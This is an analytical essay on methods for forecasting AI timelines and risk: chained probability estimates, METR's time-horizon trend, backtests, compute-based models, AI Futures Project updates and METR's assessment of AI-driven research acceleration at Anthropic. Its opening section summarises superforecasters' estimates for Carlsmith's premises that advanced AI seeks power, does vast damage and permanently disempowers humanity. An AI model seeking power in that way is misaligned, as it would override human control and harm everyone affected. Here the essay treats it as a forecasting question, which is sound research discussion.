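Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters, collected data that allow a rough comparison. The forecasts used the same method but concerned catastrophe from AI by 2070 rather than the date of AGI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had split the risk into six premises, and 21 superforecasters gave a conditional probability for each and an overall probability. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions as a team. Others joined them, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

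| Premise | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan is possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 85% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 50% | 58% |
| It seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
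| **Product of the six medians** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Median overall answer** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

Multiplying medians isn't a reliable way to test the method, since the median of a group's products can be quite different from the product of its medians. The May figures look like a clear case of the fallacy because the overall answer is five times the product, but in the first round the product was three times the overall answer.

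It is better to compare each person's own answers. In the first round, 13 of the 21 people gave an overall probability roughly equal to the product of their six answers, so they had probably just multiplied. Three gave a clearly higher probability than their product (5% against 0.007%, 15% against 0.4%, and 5% against 2.8%), and one gave a lower one (12% against 16%). The other four people's answers don't allow a fair comparison. Three of the four people who departed from their product therefore did so in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but four people are too few to establish a pattern. The data also don't show whether the overall probabilities or the products are more accurate.

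The survey asked people whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly. The question is sensible but comes too late, because anyone who has just calculated 0.4% will find it hard to forget that number. A better experiment would randomly assign people to estimate directly or in steps, and use events whose outcomes will be known within a few years.

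### Checking a product

A forecaster can do something similar on her own by writing down a direct estimate before she lists any steps. If that estimate is far from the product of her step probabilities, she has to find out which one is wrong. She can also compare the product with other people's direct estimates. The same superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, a month before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their 0.4%, though the two questions may not have defined AGI in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied about 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039. Its definition is less demanding about physical work and cost, but removing the robot and cost steps from the 2043 chain only raises the result to about 4%, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

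She can also write the chain for the opposite outcome. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland worried that Carlsmith's framing led people to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith had listed what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one can equally list what must go right for the world to be safe. For AGI, the opposite chain might require that algorithms keep falling short, that extra computing power doesn't make up for this, and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. If the probabilities of these steps multiply to 40%, and those in the original chain multiply to 0.4%, almost 60% is unaccounted for. At least one chain is then missing a route or has probabilities that are too low.

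Steps that tend to fail together are easier to judge as one. Instead of estimating five kinds of derailment separately, the forecaster can ask how likely it is that any disruption will delay AGI past 2043. The five separate estimates together imply 62%. If that seems too high for 20 years, she should revise the individual probabilities or replace them with one estimate. Algorithms, chips and spending are also better combined into one forecast of total computing power, so that rapid progress in one can offset slow progress in another.

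When there are several routes to an outcome, a forecaster should calculate the probability of each and add them, counting any overlap only once. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how this can lead to the reverse error, an overestimate. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each 10% because 1% feels too extreme, the chance that at least one works is 65%, compared with less than 10% if each were given 1%.

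## Extending measured trends and testing the method on past data

Forecasters who extend a trend start from measurements, whereas every probability in a chain of steps may be a guess. They still have to choose what to measure, which curve to fit to its past values and project forward, and which value would mean that the milestone has arrived. For example, someone might find that the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete doubles every few months, and predict that AI research will be automated when the curve reaches a month of human work. The past values help her choose the curve, but they can't show that the trend will last or that a month is the right threshold.

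### How METR measures task length

The best-known trend of this kind is in METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project's model uses as an input. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

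METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

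chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original results for GPT-5, in which the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These two points give a k of about 0.8. The fitted curve implies that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

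A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the fitting window changes the date

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon grew 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings, so it doubled about every 3.7 months between these two models.

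When the line is fitted to more points, the result depends on where it starts. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The table applies them to a rise from 16 hours to 160 hours (four working weeks, or log₂ 10 = 3.32 doublings) and to 2,000 hours (about one working year). It assumes that the horizon was 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

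| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 16 to 160 hours | 160 hours reached | 2,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 653 days | February 2028 | February 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 435 days | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 294 days | February 2027 | January 2028 |

The choice of window moves the first date by a year and the second by two. No window is neutral, because the long one has more data but includes GPT-2, which hardly resembles current systems, while the short one has few models and so is sensitive to errors in each measurement. Even for the middle window, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so a tenfold rise could take 355 to 535 days.

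In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits the forecast she made in January. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at 40. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too low.

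The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the resulting reduction in recent models' horizons at up to 20%. A 20% cut to the starting value delays a projected date by about a third of the doubling time, or between one and two months at the three rates in the table.

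The latest values are also very uncertain. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and strong models now pass nearly all of its tasks. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the middle rate. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. METR calls measurements above 16 hours, where the table starts, unreliable with this set of tasks.

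Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which could make the fits that start in 2023 or 2024 too steep. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, though the 12-hour estimate is very noisy.

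METR released a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 160 would take another seven months, until about June 2027. That is close to the date from the middle window, but the new horizons have a familiar weakness, since METR estimated how long most of the tasks take people instead of measuring it.

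### Whether task length measures real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. None of the tasks involve other people or AI agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and a computer must be able to score every answer. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Its human times also resemble those of a new hire or freelancer, because the professionals had not worked on the projects before.

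The trend may still be useful despite these objections. If the horizon for real work is ten times shorter but grows at the same rate, it reaches any given level 3.3 doubling times later, so a forecaster can add a fixed delay. If it grows more slowly, the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has some of the best evidence on this point, because it covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to AI agents between March and October 2026. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from fitting the logistic formula to those estimates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

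| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's recent trend, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew. Agents improved a lot on long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are rougher because they lie far outside the two ranges of task length. Still, a forecaster could get very different dates from the same data, depending on how reliable she thinks AI has to be. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so GPT-5's gap of about 2.5 doublings would be a fixed delay of 7 to 16 months.

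The investor and author Ramez Naam had more detailed data and tried to adjust for impossible tasks and faulty tools. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he also arrives at an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general score of AI ability, since METR hasn't measured the newest models on its old tasks. Part of the gap also depends on whose working time is used to measure task length, because someone who knows a project well may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. That still leaves a factor of at least three unexplained, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

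METR's new tasks include some that require more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Faisal adds that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

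METR has also tried measuring ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the AI produces more. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure includes the cost of failed experiments, which task length leaves out, but one contest isn't enough to establish a trend.

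### How a backtest works

Nobody can score a projection for 2030 yet, but forecasters can find out how the same method would have done in the past. They do this with a backtest, which has six steps:

1. Choose a past date and remove all data published after it.
2. Fit the curve by rules chosen without looking at the later data.
3. Project it to a date for which the result is now known.
4. Score the projection, for example by the factor by which it was wrong. If it includes probabilities, use a proper score.
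5. Repeat from several starting dates.
6. Compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change.

This small backtest compares two forecasts of a later model's time horizon. The trend forecast starts from the horizon of an earlier leading model and assumes that it doubles about every seven months, the rate METR estimated in March 2025, until the later model's release. The no-change forecast assumes that the later model will have the same horizon as the earlier one.

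| Starting model | Later model | Months ahead | Forecast | Measured | Error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | GPT-5 | 5.5 | 103 minutes | 214 minutes | 2.1× | 3.6× |
| o3, 121 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 242 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| GPT-5, 214 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 388 minutes | about 720 minutes | 1.9× | 3.4× |

Extending the trend gave a better forecast than assuming no change in all three tests, with a typical error of a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.2. But the trend forecasts were all too low, which suggests that progress had sped up. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the second and third forecasts are within METR's confidence intervals for the later models. The tests also overlap in time, so they aren't independent.

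A doubling time of four months would have reduced the typical error to a factor of about 1.3. That shouldn't count as a success for the four-month rate, because it's easy to choose a rate that fits once the results are known. The second step is there for this reason. The example also breaks the first step slightly, because most of its horizons come from METR's January 2026 table rather than the values forecasters could have seen in 2025. A stricter test would use those older values, including their mistakes.

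*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score. One such measure is an Elo rating, which is based on how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

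After the backtest, they used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and the ratings to predict AI agents' scores on three other tests. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development, they predicted that the best agents would reach 87% by the beginning of 2026 and that agents with a simple setup would reach 54%. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because their method didn't account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The backtest couldn't fully check the forecasts because it used language models' scores on a general leaderboard, whereas agents have to carry out many actions in a row.

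Fithian tested his curves by cross-validation, which usually means hiding some of the data at random and predicting it from the rest. His curves did better than METR's simpler curve under proper scoring rules, which is good evidence that they describe the existing data better. But when the hidden data are mixed in with the rest, the test only involves filling gaps, which is easier than predicting how systems that don't exist yet will perform.

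### When the trend itself changes

A backtest can show that a trend was a good guide in the past, but not that its cause will continue. Suppose AI performance has risen steadily because companies have doubled their spending on AI every year. Extending the trend will do well in every backtest until investors can no longer fund the increases. Progress can also speed up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. After twelve months, a forecaster who had extended the earlier slope would have been behind by a year of progress at the old rate, however well that slope had predicted earlier scores.

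The shape of the curve raises the same problem. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The data showed no sign of the slowdown that would distinguish an S-shaped curve. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so a small change in the data can greatly change the estimate of where the curve flattens. Until growth slows, a backtest will usually favor the exponential even if a slowdown is coming.

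Short tests are also weak evidence for long forecasts. METR's series begins in 2019, so it allows at most three separate tests of forecasts two years ahead and none of forecasts ten years ahead. Backtesting a famous trend like METR's also tends to make trend extension look more reliable than it is, because people pay attention to measures that have risen smoothly and drop those that have stalled or that AI has maxed out.

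One sensible response is to forecast with more than one slope. If a forecaster considers METR's three doubling times equally likely and starts from 16 hours in May 2026, she should put the chance of a 160-hour horizon at one-third by the end of February 2027 and two-thirds by the end of July. She should then widen the forecast to allow for error in the starting value, and leave some probability for a rate other than these three.

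## Models that compute a date from compute, task length and coding speed

A forecaster who extends a trend has to assume its slope will last or assign probabilities to several slopes. Other forecasters build decomposed models of what the slope depends on, such as computing power (compute), better algorithms and how much AI speeds up research.

### The compute needed and the compute available

Many of these models follow a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, the researcher who later underestimated METR's 2026 time horizons. Her "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain. Nobody knows the answer, so she spread her probability over a wide range of amounts. She then compared this range with the effective compute that an AI project could afford in each year:

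effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The last factor counts better algorithms as extra hardware. If a new method gets the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles. The probability of human-level AI by a given year is the probability that the affordable amount of effective compute has reached the required amount by then.

In an invented example, a forecaster's median estimate of the compute required is a million times what a company can afford today, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000). She expects spending to grow 1.5-fold a year, calculations per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.5-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 3.15 a year, or about half an order of magnitude. The last column assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year instead.

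| Growth in effective compute | Chance that it is enough | Years at 3.15-fold growth | Years at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 16% | 6 | 3 |
| 1 million-fold | 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion-fold | 84% | 18 | 9 |

The faster growth rate brings the median forward by six years, as would lowering the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000. A large error in the estimate of the brain's computation can therefore shift the median less than errors in a few annual growth rates.

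Cotra's median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Tom Davidson later added a feedback loop to her method. His model split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with updated growth rates the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

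The growth rates were therefore too low. Nobody has been able to check the compute requirement based on the brain, but by 2025 the AI Futures Project thought that benchmark trends, mainly METR's, were better evidence of how much compute is needed.

The AI Futures Project still considers the record of brain-based forecasts "surprisingly good". In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the method to predict AGI in the late 2020s, when few others expected it so soon. But those dates haven't arrived. Of these forecasts, only Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI in 2010 has reached its date. It was wrong, and he had already moved the date to 2040 in 1999.

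### The AI 2027 model

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With median settings, it gave dates in 2027 and 2028. It started from METR's time horizon but used a faster growth rate than the long-run trend, for three reasons. The doubling time already seemed to have fallen to about four months, AI might speed up research long before it could replace programmers, and each doubling might take less time than the one before.

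The third reason has the strangest consequences. Suppose that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI takes less than four years to become able to do tasks of any length, wherever it starts. The next table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

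| Horizon today | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 76 months | 37 months |

If today's horizon were 60 times shorter, the milestone would come more than two years later under the constant curve but less than seven months later under the accelerating one. A forecast that uses the accelerating curve therefore depends mostly on the choice of that curve, and much less on the measurements.

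The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in 2025, much of it about this curve. The model's creators agreed with several points and paid titotal $500 under their scheme for rewarding people who find errors. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve that relied on the gap between AI companies' internal and public models. They also conceded that a graph they posted on Twitter didn't closely represent a typical run of the model, and that one part of the model was hard to reconcile with the time horizon trend.

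They kept the accelerating curve, mainly because they think AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. That is a reasonable argument for the curve bending upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish whether the bend comes at a time horizon of a day, a month or ten years of human work.

### The December 2025 model

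The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It runs many simulations with randomly drawn inputs, each of which moves through three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model extends METR's trend to the horizon that a forecaster thinks corresponds to an Automated Coder. The trend can bend downwards if money, chips or power run short, and upwards as AI speeds up research.
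2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best researchers working without AI.
3. AI improves itself without human help. If its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each improvement comes sooner than the last. In some runs, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months. In others, progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

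The new model moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later. At median settings, the date of the superhuman coder went from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the difference arose because the group now expected AI to speed up research much less before it can do all the coding. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its forecast more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

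Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, noticed that the model's result conflicted with his intuition. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. But he had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely from intuition, and he thought it had held up well.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the group no longer relied on the time horizon alone to forecast the date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons. Nobody knows which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. The update added two methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

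Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d),

where u₀ is today's uplift, d is the doubling time and t is the time from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

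The next table changes one of his estimates at a time.

| Estimates | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Uplift of 2, doubling in 5 months, 20 needed | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 4 today | September 2027 |
| Doubling in 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling in 8 months | June 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The forecast date is least sensitive to the uplift that an Automated Coder requires, which is an advantage of uplift over the time horizon. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. But forecasters know today's uplift very poorly, and the values in the table aren't extreme.

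The 1.04 comes from an experiment that compared how long open-source developers took with and without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time by 4% for newly recruited developers and by 18% for those who had taken part in an earlier study, which corresponds to uplifts of 1.04 and 1.22. Both confidence intervals include no speedup. But developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, because they might have to work without it, so the true uplift was probably higher. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

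The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that the uplift was that large, because the survey was informal and heavy users of AI were more likely to answer. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the increase in labor productivity at about 1.6. METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word its questions differently and offer finer answer options.

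The amount of code merged gives another estimate of uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. But AI may well write more lines than people do for the same work, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

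Kokotajlo's doubling time also started from the Anthropic surveys. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually strong lengthened this to about 3.5 months. He then chose 5 months, partly because Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland thought growth was slower. If people always reported twice the true gain, the doubling time would stay the same because the factor of two cancels out, but it would change if they exaggerated more as they became more excited about AI.

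A different survey suggests much slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work, and they answered 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The part above 1 doubled about every 7 months in the first year, but at the rate they expected for the second year, it would take about 20 months to double. With a 20-month doubling time, Kokotajlo's rule would put the Automated Coder in 2033. However, people may be bad at imagining exponential growth in their own work, and value tends to rise less than speed.

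The revenue method uses better measurements. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The forecaster extends this relationship to the revenue she would expect from a company that has just built an Automated Coder. Nobody knows what that revenue would be, and it depends on prices and how much compute the company keeps for its own research.

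Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the settings for all three. The group wrote that it had tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but might still have favored its existing views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his uplift estimates.

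### METR's estimate for Anthropic

By November, METR had much more direct evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the project staff estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

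The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

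A handful of recent models also has a large effect on the slope. Anthropic had published a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

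METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed heavily in late 2025. New training methods can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

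METR says its estimate could be too high because the index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are.

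Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other companies speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The report also describes considerable disagreement within METR's team, so readers have to rely on a contested judgement.

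### From twice the pace to a date in 2027

To use METR's result, the AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration comes from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. If the overall factor is 2 and AI contributes 80% of the increase, the factor from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 when the causes add up, or 2^0.8 = 1.74 when they multiply. The multiplicative formula turns METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4.

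Making all progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using the full factor of 2. Effective compute grows because companies add hardware and because researchers find better algorithms. If each contributes half of the growth and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to contribute three times as much as before:

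½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labor × compute for experiments). If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the rate requires four times as much labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra then raises her estimate of the labor required from this range of four to nine times to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the result very uncertain.

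A tenfold uplift is close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff reported in October for the company's best internal model. But METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal, low-effort Slack polls. If Greenblatt's earlier estimate of 1.6 had been right, algorithms would have improved about √1.6 = 1.26 times as fast, and overall progress would have sped up by only 13% to 18%. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026.

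METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project's model even more. In August, Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The group responded by filtering the simulations, keeping only those runs in which the speedup was about 1.7 in November. It also tried several simpler methods:

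| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 times in November | February 2027 |
| Filtered model, also 1.2 times in May | Later than February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Sometime in 2027 |
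| Self-reported labor uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Six of the seven rows give or allow for a date in 2027, but they aren't independent evidence, because nearly all of them depend on METR's report, on data that Anthropic published or on what Anthropic's staff said about themselves. If Anthropic's recent index scores overstate its progress, several of the dates would shift together.

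Filtering also treats an uncertain estimate as if it were an observation. Suppose that METR would have a 60% chance of reporting a doubled pace if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it were lower. Starting from the model's 4%, the probability that the contribution really is that large would be

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

The 60% and 10% are invented, but they show what accepting the 1.7 involves. A forecaster who trusts either the August model or METR's result has good reason to doubt the other. Doubting the model includes doubting the unusual runs that survived the filter. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and couldn't reach a strong conclusion, but they still used the model for one of their estimates.

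### Evidence against a date in 2027

OpenAI's data suggest a smaller effect. Its researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their best coding agents for three months. If the other 60% with agents can do as much as the full team without them, each person's uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is far below 10, although the total uplift would be higher if a team that lost its best agents still had weaker ones.

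The agents' abilities are also very uneven. OpenAI found that they succeeded on 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks for launching them and 25% of tasks for writing the code that runs finished models. Together with the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% time horizon, this makes it hard to see how its agents could replace researchers within a year. Naam's critique of METR's chart supports this conclusion, but it relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. Anthropic could be far ahead of both, but that would be surprising given how similar the companies' public models are.

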